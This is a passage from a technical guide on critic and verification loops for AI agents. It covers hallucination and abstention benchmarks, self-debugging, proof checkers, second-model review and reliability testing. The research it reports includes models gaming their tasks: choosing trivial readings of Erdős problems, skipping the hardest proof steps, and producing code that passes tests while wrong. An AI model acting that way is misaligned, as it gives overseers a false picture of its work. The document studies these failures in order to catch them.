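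Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested the incentive on four frontier models in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. Each model answered 4,326 short factual questions from the SimpleQA benchmark. In a second condition, the model wrote two independent answers, compared them, and abstained if they disagreed. The published scores imply the following shares, to within about a point:

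| Model | Condition | Right | Wrong | Withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | One answer | 71% | 28% | 1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Consistency check | 61% | 9% | 30% |
| GPT-5 | One answer | 49% | 44% | 7% |
| GPT-5 | Consistency check | 42% | 14% | 44% |
| Grok 4 | One answer | 49% | 47% | 4% |
| Grok 4 | Consistency check | 36% | 15% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | One answer | 37% | 30% | 33% |
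| Claude Opus 4.5 | Consistency check | 34% | 20% | 46% |

The check reduced wrong answers for every model, by two thirds for three of them, but all four would score lower on a leaderboard that counts only right answers. Reporting only that Gemini's hallucinations fell 68% would also be incomplete, because the check withheld about ten right answers per hundred questions. It removed 19 wrong answers for those ten, so the trade is worthwhile if a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a right answer does good.

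### Telling a model when to abstain

An instruction such as "answer only if you are 90% sure" probably takes less computation than a second answer. The four frontier models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but at 75% and 90% they all still gave so many wrong answers that they would have scored higher by abstaining every time.

Small models can respond to how the option to abstain is worded and almost ignore the threshold. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a stated threshold of 75%, they abstained on 20% of questions. Adding a line that allowed only an answer or the words "I abstain" raised the abstention rate to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the rate by less than one percentage point.

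The harness can apply the threshold itself, using the model's estimate of how likely its answer is to be true. This estimate is first adjusted using questions with known answers. In Moon's tests, this method clearly beat the "I abstain" line at a threshold of 50%. At a threshold of 75%, it did worse than the line when Moon worked out the adjustment on one set of questions and applied it to another. The adjustment therefore needs questions like those the agent will face.

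### Training a model to check itself

Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues (2026), in *Do I Really Know*, trained small open models to do something like Chain-of-Verification within a single reply. Their method, VeriFY, first generates training examples. The model answers a trivia question, then a related question without seeing its first answer, and then the original question again. Another model judges whether the first and last answers agree. The example ends with the answer if they agree and with an abstention if they don't.

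The researchers kept only examples in which agreement went with a correct first answer and disagreement with a wrong one, which required an answer key. The model could learn the false answers in these examples. The best versions of VeriFY avoid this by leaving false answers in the context but not training the model to write them.

The table compares VeriFY with refusal training and a sampling method on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. Refusal training teaches a model to decline questions it previously got wrong. The sampling method generates several answers and abstains if they disagree.

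| Model | Method | Right | Wrong | Withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | None | 77.0% | 22.0% | 0.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Refusal training | 64.3% | 6.9% | 28.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Sampling | 74.0% | 11.3% | 14.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | VeriFY | 74.7% | 10.0% | 15.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 79.9% | 14.8% | 5.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Refusal training | 70.2% | 9.5% | 20.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Sampling | 58.4% | 2.1% | 39.5% |
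| Llama-3.1-8B | VeriFY | 75.8% | 9.7% | 14.5% |

VeriFY cut Gemma's wrong answers by more than half and lost about two right answers per hundred questions. Sampling did almost as well for Gemma without training, although it needs extra calls for every question. For Llama, VeriFY gave 17 more right answers per hundred questions than sampling but also about eight more wrong ones, so sampling is preferable if a wrong answer does more than about 2.3 times as much harm as a right one does good.

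The skill partly carried over to other questions. On HotpotQA, a version of VeriFY raised Gemma-2-9B's accuracy from 44% to 56% on the questions it answered, but the trained model withheld about a fifth of the answers that the untrained model had got right.

Training a model on examples from another model family did not work. Qwen2.5-7B correctly withheld 21% of its answers after training on its own examples, but only 0.3% after training on Gemma's. Abstentions in the examples reflect gaps in the knowledge of the model that produced them, and another model may have different gaps.

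### What memory cannot reveal

All these checks compare a model's answers with other answers from the same model, and they work best on guesses. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, it gave three different dates, so asking a second time would have shown that the first answer was unreliable. Such guesses are common for facts that appear only once in the training text. The 2025 paper derives a lower bound on these errors. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, a model that has had only its initial training should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

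As with voting, asking again does not expose an error that the model makes every time. Suppose a newspaper misreported port B's 2023 count, 2.6 million, as the figure for 2024, and hundreds of websites copied it. A model trained on those sites will repeat the error in the draft, in its answer to a separate verification question and in a fresh session. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain* (2026) notes that models also repeat familiar human misconceptions.

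The SimpleQA results suggest how often this happens. After the consistency check, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4 still had about a third as many wrong answers as before, and Claude Opus 4.5 had two thirds as many. Opus had already declined a third of the questions without the check, so its remaining errors may have been mostly ones it made consistently. Asking it a third or fourth time would probably have removed few of them.

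### Checking against a source

The checker needs a document to find such an error. RARR, a 2023 method by Gao and colleagues, retrieves evidence for a finished answer and revises the answer to fit that evidence. SAFE checks each claim with a search engine. Both follow the pattern of Chain-of-Verification, but the answers to the verification questions come from outside the model.

Marin (2026), in *Design Loops, Not Prompts*, compared a source-based check with self-critique on 120 factual questions. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the answers and GPT-5.5 graded them. In the source-based loop, a program converted the question, the answer and a source text into numerical vectors and measured how close the answer was to the source. If the answer was too far from the source, the harness gave the model the source and prompted it to rewrite the answer, up to three times.

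| Condition | False answers |
|---|---|
| From memory, no check | 40.0% |
| From memory, with self-critique | 43.3% |
| From memory, with source-based check | 19.2% |
| Source in the context from the start | 5.8% |

The source-based loop halved the rate of false answers, while self-critique made no clear difference. But the model did far better when it had the source before it started writing. Most of the benefit therefore probably came from the source, which the loop passed on only when the program flagged a problem. Marin did not test a source-based check on answers written with the source in view, so the experiment cannot show whether it would have removed any of the remaining 5.8%. An early run with a different model did not show the same gain from the loop.

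The measurement also depends on having the right source, because it detects whether an answer stays close to a text. On a benchmark of common misconceptions, it was no better than chance at separating true answers from false ones.

An agent that has searched the web still needs a check on how it used the results. Min and colleagues examined 30 claims by PerplexityAI that human checkers had marked as unsupported. Thirteen of these each contradicted a single sentence in Wikipedia. For example, the system had turned a baseball player's award for Pitcher of the Week into Pitcher of the Year. Comparing the claim with the sentence would catch this error. Another seven were harder to check because the evidence against them was that an entire page did not mention something, such as an actress's role in a film. They also found that whether a statement had a citation had little to do with whether it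 was correct.

Research agents now try to connect each claim to its evidence while they write. Google Research's *Science One Framework* tags every factual claim in a paper with the name of the file that supports it, and a separate verifier compares the claim with that file. References come from a literature search, never from the model's memory. These measures address invented references and numbers that do not match the experiment's records. A claim based on a faulty experiment would still pass, because it would match the faulty record.

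Claims that involve arithmetic allow a stricter test. *SoK* describes VeriFin, which takes figures from companies' official filings and uses a mathematical solver to check the claims. VeriFin accepted none of 600 false test claims, while other methods accepted 6 to 92.

In the ports job, the harness can look for the quoted sentence on the saved page, as before, and add the three counts itself. A model is useful for checking claims that paraphrase a page, such as "port B recovered strongly in 2024". It should receive one claim at a time, with the passage the agent cited, and label the claim as supported, contradicted or not settled by the passage. If the passage doesn't settle the claim, the agent can search again or remove the claim, and the builder should count the removals.

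### How often recent models state falsehoods

Published hallucination rates differ mainly because studies use different tests. The table shows false answers as a share of all questions, from studies published in 2026.

| Model | Setting | False answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge | about 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | HaluEval questions, from memory | 40% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | HaluEval questions, with the source | 5.8% |
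| GPT-5 | SimpleQA, no instruction about abstaining | 44% |
| GPT-5 | Invented species, "NA" allowed | 2.5% |
| Grok 4 | SimpleQA, no instruction about abstaining | 47% |
| Grok 4 | Invented species, "NA" allowed | 4% |

*Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* tested 57 models on 200 made-up microbes, using a prompt that explicitly allowed "NA" for an unknown species. Hallucination rates ranged from 0.5% for GPT-5-nano to 92% for Llama-3.2-3B. GPT-5 and Grok 4 almost always reported having no information about a made-up name, and the option to answer "NA" probably contributed to this. Yet both gave false answers to nearly half of SimpleQA's questions about real but obscure facts.

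A hallucination rate depends heavily on its denominator. Live in the Future, a blog, reports that GPT-5.5 reached a record 57% accuracy on AA-Omniscience in spring 2026 and had a hallucination rate of nearly 90%. The benchmark calculates that rate only over the questions a model does not answer correctly, as the share it answers falsely instead of declining. GPT-5.5 therefore gave false answers to nearly nine tenths of the remaining 43%, or about 38% of all questions, and declined only about 5%.

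All these models came out before autumn 2026, so newer ones may do better. The rates are also for single short answers, while an agent's report contains many claims. If each of the eight claims in the ports paragraph had a 5.8% chance of being false, independently of the others, 38% of such paragraphs would contain at least one false claim, even though the model had the source for every claim.

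## Critics that use tests, tools or a second model

A web page can show how many passengers port B handled, but not whether a program works or a proof is valid. To check programs and proofs, a builder can use a program that decides correctness, a tool that returns evidence, a model trained to verify, or a second general model. These are listed in order of how much they usually add beyond what the first model could have supplied itself, starting with the most.

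### Programs that decide correctness

A checker is sound if it accepts only correct answers. For example, a program can check a travel plan against a timetable or a sum against its parts. The harness runs the checker on each draft, gives the model the result and stops when a draft passes or the loop reaches a limit.

Code is the most common case, although tests cover only part of what a program must do. In *Teaching Large Language Models to Self-Debug*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2023) had a model write a program, ran the program on unit tests (inputs paired with expected outputs) and asked the model to fix it if any test failed. The model could also explain its code line by line before fixing it. The loop allowed up to ten rounds, but most successful repairs took no more than three.

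The table shows accuracy on MBPP, a set of short Python tasks, and TransCoder, a set of translations from C++ to Python. In the column "Explanation, no tests", the model judged its code by explaining it, without running the tests. In the next column, the tests ran, but the model was told only that its code was wrong.

| Task | Model | First attempt | Explanation, no tests | Tests, "wrong" only | Test results and explanation |
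|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP | Codex | 61.4% | 64.4% | 68.2% | 69.8% |
| MBPP | GPT-3.5 | 67.6% | 68.2% | 70.8% | 74.2% |
| MBPP | GPT-4 | 72.8% | 76.0% | 78.8% | 80.4% |
| TransCoder | Codex | 80.4% | 83.9% | 89.3% | 92.5% |
| TransCoder | GPT-3.5 | 89.1% | 89.1% | 91.6% | 92.7% |
| TransCoder | GPT-4 | 77.3% | 78.0% | 80.9% | 90.4% |

Running the tests helped every model more than explanation alone. The gains on MBPP are more convincing than those on TransCoder, because the MBPP prompt included only one test per task and two stayed hidden until the final scoring. The TransCoder prompt included all ten tests.

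A loop like this can improve results because the feedback may lead to a better next attempt and because the checker stops the loop from discarding a right answer. *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) separated these two effects in tests of GPT-4 on 100 problems of each of four kinds. In the Game of 24, the model combines four numbers to make 24. In graph colouring, it colours points so that no two linked points share a colour. Blocksworld requires a plan for stacking blocks, and Mystery Blocksworld disguises the same problem with unrelated words.

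In one version, GPT-4 criticised its own answers for up to 15 rounds. In others, a sound checker replaced GPT-4 as the critic and reported either that the answer was wrong or what the first error was. In the last version, GPT-4 received no feedback, and the harness resent the original prompt until the checker accepted an answer.

| Problem | One answer | GPT-4 as critic | Checker, "wrong" only | Checker, first error | Checker, 15 fresh tries | Checker, 25 fresh tries |
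|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 36% | 38% | 28% | 42% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 38% | 37% | 40% | 44% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 60% | 87% | 68% | 72% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 10% | 8% | 9% | 14% |

Stechly and colleagues conclude that most of the gain comes from having enough guesses and a sound checker, and that the content of the critique matters little. Three of the four rows support this. But in Blocksworld, naming the first error raised success from 60% to 87%, more than 25 fresh tries achieved. GPT-4's results on TransCoder also depended heavily on seeing the test results. Builders with useful error messages should pass them to the model, but also try plain resampling, which needs much shorter prompts.

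Without the checker, a majority vote over 15 answers scored between 4% and 42%, about the same as a single answer. As a critic, GPT-4 failed at graph colouring because it rejected 113 of 118 correct colourings, so the loop kept replacing right answers until it ran out of rounds.

A sound checker also cannot supply an answer that the model never produces. If GPT-4 had a 16% chance of solving every colouring problem on each try, 15 tries would solve 93% of them. In fact, 15 tries solved 40%, so its chance on many of the problems must have been far below the 16% average.

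### Proof checkers

In formal languages such as Lean and Coq, a computer can check every step of a mathematical proof. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) describes Aria, a system that proves statements about software in Coq. One agent writes a proof. If Coq rejects it, another agent receives the error message and the part still to be proved, and revises the proof until Coq accepts it or the attempts run out. Aria proved all 4,257 statements in its campaign in about 380 hours, with no human intervention after the start.

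One model can write a proof and another can formalise it. In *Semi-Autonomous Formalization of the Vlasov-Maxwell-Landau Equilibrium* (2026), Gemini wrote the proof of a result in plasma physics and Claude turned it into about 10,000 lines of Lean. Either model could make mistakes, but Lean rejects any proof with an invalid step.

The length of a chain is no obstacle when a program can verify every step. The most extreme example so far is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic used Claude to find the proof, which he released on 20 November 2026, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) in the newsletter Understanding AI. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, far more than any person could review. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of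 the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), after several independent checks.

A proof checker verifies that a proof establishes the formal statement, but it doesn't check whether the statement means what people intended. "Every whole number above 5 and below 3 is prime" has a valid proof, because no such number exists. Lean also defines division by zero as zero, so a carelessly written theorem can hold for a reason unrelated to the original question. People therefore still have to read the statement and its definitions. This is manageable for the Riemann hypothesis, which takes only a few lines to state, but harder when an agent translates a vague request into a formal statement and then proves its own version.

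A certificate also does little to explain a proof. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) is a readable account, written with ChatGPT's help, of a Lean proof that an AI system found. The Lean proof raised confidence that the result was correct but was hard for a mathematician to follow.

### Wrong answers that pass the tests

Most programs have no formal specification, so builders rely on tests that some wrong programs also pass. Suppose a share c of the model's attempts is right and always passes, and a wrong attempt passes with probability f. The share of passing attempts that are wrong is then

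(1 − c)·f / (c + (1 − c)·f)

Tests that are adequate for easy tasks can be nearly worthless for hard ones. If 5% of wrong programs pass the tests, about 5% of accepted programs are wrong when the model is right half the time, 31% when it is right 10% of the time, and 83% when it is right 1% of the time. Retrying until a program passes makes the loop accept an answer more often but does not change these shares.

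The model can also write extra tests itself, as in *Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation* (2025). The harness runs the program, but the model predicts the expected output. If the model misreads the task, it may repeat the mistake in both the program and the test. If it gets only the expected output wrong, a correct program will fail the test. Tests that a person wrote before seeing the code are less likely to have either problem, and keeping some of them hidden from the agent shows whether it has merely fitted the program to the visible ones.

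### Evidence from tools

A search engine or calculator returns evidence that a model still has to interpret. *CRITIC* (2023) uses this in a general loop in which the model drafts an answer, checks it with external tools, writes a critique based on the results and revises the draft. The loop stops when the model judges the answer correct in its critique or after a set number of rounds. The method needs only examples in the prompt, with no training. Stechly and colleagues credit the paper with first noting that a model's own critique can do worse than sound verification.

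A tool can expose an error only if the model uses it to check the right thing. For example, a calculator will show that 4.2, 2.6 and 1.4 add up to 8.2, even though 2.6 is the wrong count for port B. Checking claims against retrieved sources has the same limit.

Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) report in *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* that Aletheia, Google DeepMind's agent for research mathematics, often cited papers that did not exist when it had no web access. Web access alone did not stop this, but obviously invented references became much rarer after the model was trained extensively in using search. It still made subtler errors, in one case citing a real 1976 paper by Galambos for a "classical result" that is not in it. Checking only that a reference exists would not catch this kind of error.

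A Python interpreter, by contrast, barely reduced Aletheia's calculation errors. Feng and colleagues suggest the model was already good at calculation. A builder should therefore find out which errors an agent makes before adding a tool.

### Verifiers for proofs in ordinary language

Most mathematicians write proofs in ordinary language, which no program can fully check. Since 2025, several systems have used a language model to check such proofs instead, and their success is a partial exception to the poor record of self-review.

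In *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, Huang and Yang (2025) used only prompts. A model writes a solution and improves it once. In a separate call, the same model acts as a strict grader and lists critical errors and gaps in the justification. An optional call removes mistaken complaints from the list, and the model then revises its solution. The harness accepts a solution only after it passes the grader five times.

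The pipeline solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad with Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 or GPT-5. When each model instead wrote 32 solutions and picked the best, the scores were between 21% and 38%. The pipeline had no fixed number of attempts, so the comparison did not hold compute equal. Huang and Yang note that Gemini almost always used up its reasoning budget on the first draft. Part of the gain may therefore have come from letting the model continue working. They did not measure the verifier's error rate, but observed that it seldom missed critical errors and sometimes flagged steps that were nearly trivial.

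Requiring a proof to pass several checks makes it less likely that a flawed proof gets through, but means rejecting some correct ones. If the verifier misses a flaw 20% of the time and its errors are independent, the flawed proof passes five checks only 0.03% of the time. More checks don't help if the verifier never detects the flaw. If the verifier also rejects a correct proof 10% of the time, the correct proof passes all five checks only 59% of the time.

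Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a model to verify proofs. Mathematicians scored proofs as 1 (complete), 0.5 (minor errors) or 0 (fatally flawed), and the verifier earned rewards for matching their scores. It could still give a bad proof the right score while inventing the fault, so they trained a second model to judge whether the reported faults were real. When they included its judgement in the reward, the average quality score of the verifier's reports, given by the second model rather than by people, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the verifier's scoring accuracy stayed the same.

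They then trained the proof writer to assess its own work honestly. Before this training, a model that wrote and assessed a proof in one reply tended to call the proof correct even when the verifier easily found flaws.

For the hardest problems, the system started with 64 proofs and checked each 64 times. In each round, it took the 64 best proofs, paired each with eight of the reports from these checks, and wrote a revision for every pair, producing 512 new proofs. It stopped when a proof passed all 64 checks or after 16 rounds. If the checks were independent, even a 1% false-alarm rate would make a correct proof fail this test almost half the time. The system fully solved five of six problems from the 2025 Olympiad and 11 of 12 from the 2024 Putnam, a contest for undergraduates. It scored 118 out of 120 on the Putnam, compared with the best human score of 90.

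Revision may not always be necessary. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) cites Nomos, a system that did very well on the 2025 Putnam by writing many solutions in parallel, scoring them and combining the best, without giving feedback to the model that wrote the solutions.

### How often an accepted proof was wrong

Aletheia has a generator, a verifier and a reviser, all built on Gemini. They work in a cycle until the verifier approves a proof or the attempts run out. Feng and colleagues found that when the verifier was given only the finished proof, without the reasoning that led to it, the model recognised flaws it had missed while writing. They suggest that long reasoning may make a wrong solution look better supported than it is.

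Experts graded the proofs that Aletheia returned, which shows how far its verifier's approval could be trusted:

| Problems | Share answered | Correct among answers |
|---|---|---|
| 30 olympiad-level problems | 97% | 96% |
| Exercises at PhD level | under 60% | over 82% |
| FirstProof, 10 research problems, two runs | 60% | 75% |
| 700 open problems posed by Paul Erdős | 30% | 31.5% |

The verifier's approval was a less reliable sign of a correct proof on harder problems. This is partly because the Erdős run used an earlier, weaker model, but an imperfect verifier's approval also becomes less reliable when fewer drafts are correct. Suppose a verifier approves 90% of correct proofs and 10% of wrong ones. If half the drafts are correct, 90% of the approved proofs are correct, but that share falls to 32% if only one draft in 20 is correct.

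On the Erdős problems, Aletheia returned 212 candidate solutions, of which the experts could clearly grade 200. They found 137 fundamentally flawed and 63 technically correct, but only 13 of the 63 answered the question Erdős meant. The other 50 relied on an unintended reading of the problem, which often made it trivial. Feng and colleagues observe that the model tends to choose the interpretation that is easiest to answer. The verifier accepted these readings because, like a proof checker, it checked the argument against the agent's interpretation of the problem.

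On average, each of the 13 meaningful answers required Aletheia to attempt about 54 problems and people to assess about 16 candidates. Nine of the 13 were already in the literature. These ratios do not measure Aletheia's general ability, since many of the 700 problems may be beyond any current method.

FirstProof better shows how much repeated runs help. Both runs returned answers to the same six problems. Experts judged four correct in one run and five in the other, and each problem was answered correctly at least once. The agent's verifier had approved all 12 proofs, so experts were needed to identify the correct ones.

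Feng and colleagues also tested Gemini Deep Think, the underlying system without Aletheia's loop, on the 13 Erdős problems. It solved eight with about twice the compute. This favours the loop, but the comparison is biased, since the 13 were chosen because Aletheia had solved them.

Verification can also target a known weakness. *QED* (2026), which describes a system for research problems, reports that models skipped the hardest part of a proof and elaborated on easy steps. The system therefore requires the model writing the proof to mark its key original steps, and the verifier enforces this. QED solved 5 of 18 research projects. Other systems store approved results for later steps to use. According to *Turing Agent* (2026), Danus and Ansatz approve these results after review by a language model rather than a formal check, so an error that the review misses can spread to later steps.

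### False alarms

A critic that objects too often wastes work even if it never makes an answer worse. *LUCID* (Murugaboopathy, Daoud and Jerzak, 2026) compared GPT-5-mini's grades for steps in solutions to mathematics problems with those of human experts. The experts marked 91.6% of the steps in the test set as sound. GPT-5-mini was too strict, especially with calculations and late steps.

At the published rates, GPT-5-mini would flag about 162 of every 1,000 steps, including only about 18 of the 84 that were unsound. A builder would have to investigate about nine flags to find one real fault, and would still miss almost four faults in five. The scoring is somewhat harsh on the model because steps that experts had marked as neutral counted as unsound.

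Murugaboopathy and colleagues then told GPT-5-mini how its grades differed from the experts' and had it grade again. This time it flagged about 93 steps, about 17 of them correctly. False alarms fell by almost half, but the model found no more of the real faults. The feedback made it less strict but no better at telling sound steps from unsound ones. Such feedback can help a critic that is capable but too severe, though it requires a sample of steps graded by experts. They also found that it could make a critic worse if its strictness was already about right.

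Missing context also produces false alarms. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to examine a proof with a well-hidden error that Aletheia had written for FirstProof. The proof also relied on an assumption that specialists take for granted, and a verifier not given this convention was likely to report the assumption as the flaw. To test whether the model could find the real error, the researchers had to state the assumption and remove a second argument that depended on the first. An agent's critic likewise needs the conventions of its task, such as whether "passengers" includes children.

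### A second general model

Many builders have one general model review another's work. Zhang and Shrestha (2026), in *Review Rarely Beats the Stronger Model*, point out that such reviews usually get credit for any improvement on the first answer. But if the reviewer is the stronger model, it may be supplying answers it could have given alone. Zhang and Shrestha therefore compared the final answer with the stronger model's answer when it worked alone.

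They formed 48 pairs from 12 open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. The models in each pair reviewed each other's work, giving 96 combinations of writer and reviewer. The reviewer received the question, the writer's full response and a warning that the response might be wrong, then returned a final answer. The questions covered mathematics (2,500), general knowledge (2,500), code (832) and reasoning (901). Programs graded all the answers.

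The table sorts the 96 directions by whether the difference was statistically clear:

| Final answer after review | Stronger model reviews | Weaker model reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Worse than the writer alone | 1 | 22 |
| No clear difference from the writer | 5 | 18 |
| Better than the writer, worse than the stronger model | 22 | not possible |
| Better than the writer, level with the stronger model | 19 | not possible |
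| Better than the stronger model alone | 1 | 8 |

Only nine directions beat the stronger model alone. When Qwen3-8B reviewed Llama-3.1-8B's mathematics, accuracy was 33.2 points higher than Llama's own, but 6.4 points lower than Qwen's, because Qwen alone scored 39.6 points above Llama. On average, accuracy after a review by the stronger model was 3.1 points below that model's own, and accuracy after a review by the weaker model was 1.6 points below the writer's own.

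### Why reviewers followed the first answer

Zhang and Shrestha attribute the losses to anchoring, in which a reviewer stays close to the answer it has just read. In one of their questions, the models had to count the natural numbers below 1,000 that have exactly three divisors. These are the squares of primes, and 31 squared is 961, so the answer is the number of primes up to 31, which is 11. Llama-3.1-8B listed the primes only up to 29 and answered 10. Qwen3-8B, working alone, listed them all and answered 11. When it reviewed Llama's answer, it correctly wrote that the primes go up to 31, but then copied the list that stopped at 29 and answered 10.

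On questions that the reviewer could answer correctly on its own but the writer could not, the final answer was right 40% of the time when the reviewer was the stronger model and 17% when it was the weaker one. Most of the wrong final answers were the same as the writer's.

A control experiment shows that a second pass alone does not explain the lost answers. In one set of mathematics questions, Qwen3-8B had 254 right answers that Ministral-8B had missed. It kept 253 of them when it reviewed its own answers but only 157 when it reviewed Ministral's. Telling the reviewer to commit to its own answer before using the other model's did not help. Across four directions of review, reviewers kept 55% of such answers with this instruction, compared with 61% under the ordinary prompt. The other model's solution was already in the reviewer's context, and the answer the reviewer committed to was often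 different from the one it gave when working alone.

Reasoning before answering made Qwen3-8B anchor less to a weaker writer. When reviewing Llama, it kept 93% of these answers, up from 77% without reasoning. It still tended to follow the stronger Qwen3-32B, and with either writer it scored about three points lower than it did alone. These were small tests of one model, and the main experiment had reasoning switched off and included no leading commercial models. Zhang and Shrestha cite another 2026 study with a similar outcome for coding agents. Claude's review raised Codex's score from 71.6% to 89.7%, but Claude alone scored 91.4%.

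### Choosing between two independent answers

A second model can still be useful. On average, the weaker model in a pair was right on 7.5% of all questions where the stronger one was wrong. To collect some of these answers, Zhang and Shrestha let both models answer separately and used a small classifier to choose between the answers. Its inputs included the models' token probabilities, answer lengths and whether the models agreed.

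The table compares each method with the stronger model alone. Cost is the number of parameters multiplied by the tokens read and written.

| Method | Cost | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger model reviews the weaker | 2.8 times | −3.0 points |
| Weaker model reviews the stronger | 2.6 times | −1.6 points |
| Classifier picks one of two answers | 1.9 times | +1.2 points |

All three methods make two model calls. Selection uses fewer tokens because neither model has to read the other's full response, and it is more accurate because neither can influence the other. If output tokens count four times as much as input tokens, the savings nearly disappear, but the difference in accuracy remains.

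The gain of 1.2 points is only about 15% of what a perfect choice would add. The classifier also needs training questions with known answers, 1,000 per pair for mathematics and knowledge. Picking the answer with the higher average token probability needs no training questions, but it scored 3.7 points below the stronger model. A specialised judge model that read both answers gained 4.1 points for an extra fee of at most $0.21 per 1,000 questions. Selection can't produce a right answer when both candidates are wrong. Reviews by the stronger model did so on 2.9% of questions, but they gave a wrong answer on another 1.9%, where both models had been right.

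Choosing between two models' answers can fix fewer errors when the models are related, because related models tend to fail on the same questions. In Zhang and Shrestha's reasoning test, two pairs of models each had a four-point gap in accuracy. Qwen3-8B correctly answered 25% of the questions that the larger Qwen3-32B missed, while Qwen3-4B correctly answered 38% of those missed by Mistral-Small-24B, a model from another developer. This is only one comparison, and the researchers picked these pairs because one model was right on unusually many or few of the questions the other missed. The result agrees with evidence that accurate models often share wrong answers, so using another developer's model reduces the overlap but doesn't remove it.

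### A procedure for choosing a critic

The choice depends on what can be checked and on what a missed error would cost.

1. List the conditions that a correct result must meet, and have someone compare the list with the original request. In the ports job, this is the point at which to ask whether "passengers" means people or journeys.
2. Write a program for every condition that a program can decide. Feed it answers that are wrong on purpose and count how many pass. If many do, strengthen the tests before allowing more retries.
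3. For conditions that depend on outside facts, have the harness fetch the evidence and show the critic the relevant passage.
4. If some conditions still need judgement, first measure the strongest affordable model by itself. Then compare a review with two separate answers and a choice between them, at the same cost.
5. Test the critic on examples with known answers, as hard as the real work. Record the share of errors it catches and the number of flags it raises for each real error.
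6. Compare the cost of a missed error with the cost of investigating those flags. If a critic raises nine flags per real error and each takes five minutes to investigate, finding one error costs 45 minutes. That is too much for a typing mistake in an internal note and very little for a wrong payment.
7. If a missed error would be serious or impossible to undo, don't let a model's approval release the result. Require an exact check or a person's decision, and let the agent return "not found".

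For an internal summary of the three ports, a program can check the quoted sentences, the year and the total, so a second model is probably unnecessary. If the same figures will set the fees in a contract, a person should also check them against the three pages.

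## Testing whether the finished agent is more reliable

A critic can do well in its own trial without improving the whole agent. It may catch errors that a later step would have fixed anyway, or use up actions the agent needed to finish the task. To find out whether the finished agent is more reliable, a builder has to compare it with simpler agents on the same tasks. This comparison takes more runs than the 50-task pilot, which only helps decide whether to switch a critic on.

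### Setting up the comparison

1. Collect tasks like those the agent will meet, and write down what counts as success before running anything. Keep them apart from the tasks used to tune the prompts.
2. Run the plain agent on every task several times.
3. Run the chained or self-critical agent on the same tasks, the same number of times and with the same tools.
4. Do the same with an equal-cost baseline, such as the plain agent with a larger reasoning budget, or with several attempts and a vote.
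5. Compare the agents task by task.

The tasks need checking first. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested agents on τ-bench, where they serve simulated customers. The researchers left out 24 of the 50 airline tasks because others had found faults in them, such as wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions. Removing these tasks raised the agents' accuracy. It also made their confidence match their results better, since a wrong answer key makes an agent that is confidently right look overconfident.

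A grader should give full marks to a reference solution and none to an agent that does nothing. Peng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran both checks on the 97 data-analysis tasks from industrial quality control in *DMAIC-Bench*. The grader passed both, but experts disagreed with its labels on 5 of 60 sampled decisions.

Clarifying the instructions partway through a comparison can also distort the result. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) rewrote the instructions in OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer tasks, to spell out what the grader required. The share of tasks that GPT-5 solved in all three runs rose from 45% to 58%. A builder who clarifies the instructions after testing the plain agent, but before testing it with a critic, would wrongly credit the critic with such a gain.

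Where possible, the grader should check the end result rather than the conversation. In *AgentWorld* (Agarwal, Das and colleagues, 2026), a model judge gave a failing grade to a customer-support agent's conversation with an impatient customer, but the agent reached the required result in all 16 reruns of the same task.

A baseline with the same retry limit shows how much of a gain comes from extra attempts. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues let agents retry a failed task up to five times, either with no explanation of the failure or with a simulated user explaining what was missing. The table gives the share of tasks solved in all three runs.

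| Model | No retries | Retries without explanation | Retries with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45.4% | 55.7% | 63.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.2% | 66.8% | 70.6% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 35.7% | 49.6% | 63.4% |

Retrying without an explanation produced at least half of each model's total gain. Comparing only the first and last columns would have made the explanations seem about twice as useful as they were. The two conditions had the same retry limit but may have used different numbers of tokens. Both also required a signal that the run had failed, which is often unavailable when an agent is in use.

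### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Two measures summarise repeated runs. If an agent succeeds at a task with probability p on each independent run, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all of them do. For a set of tasks, a builder calculates the measure for each task and then averages. Raising the average success rate to the power k gives a different number, as these two invented agents show:

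| Agent | Average success | pass@8 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always solves 8 of 10 tasks, never the other 2 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Solves every task 80% of the time | 80% | over 99.9% | 17% |

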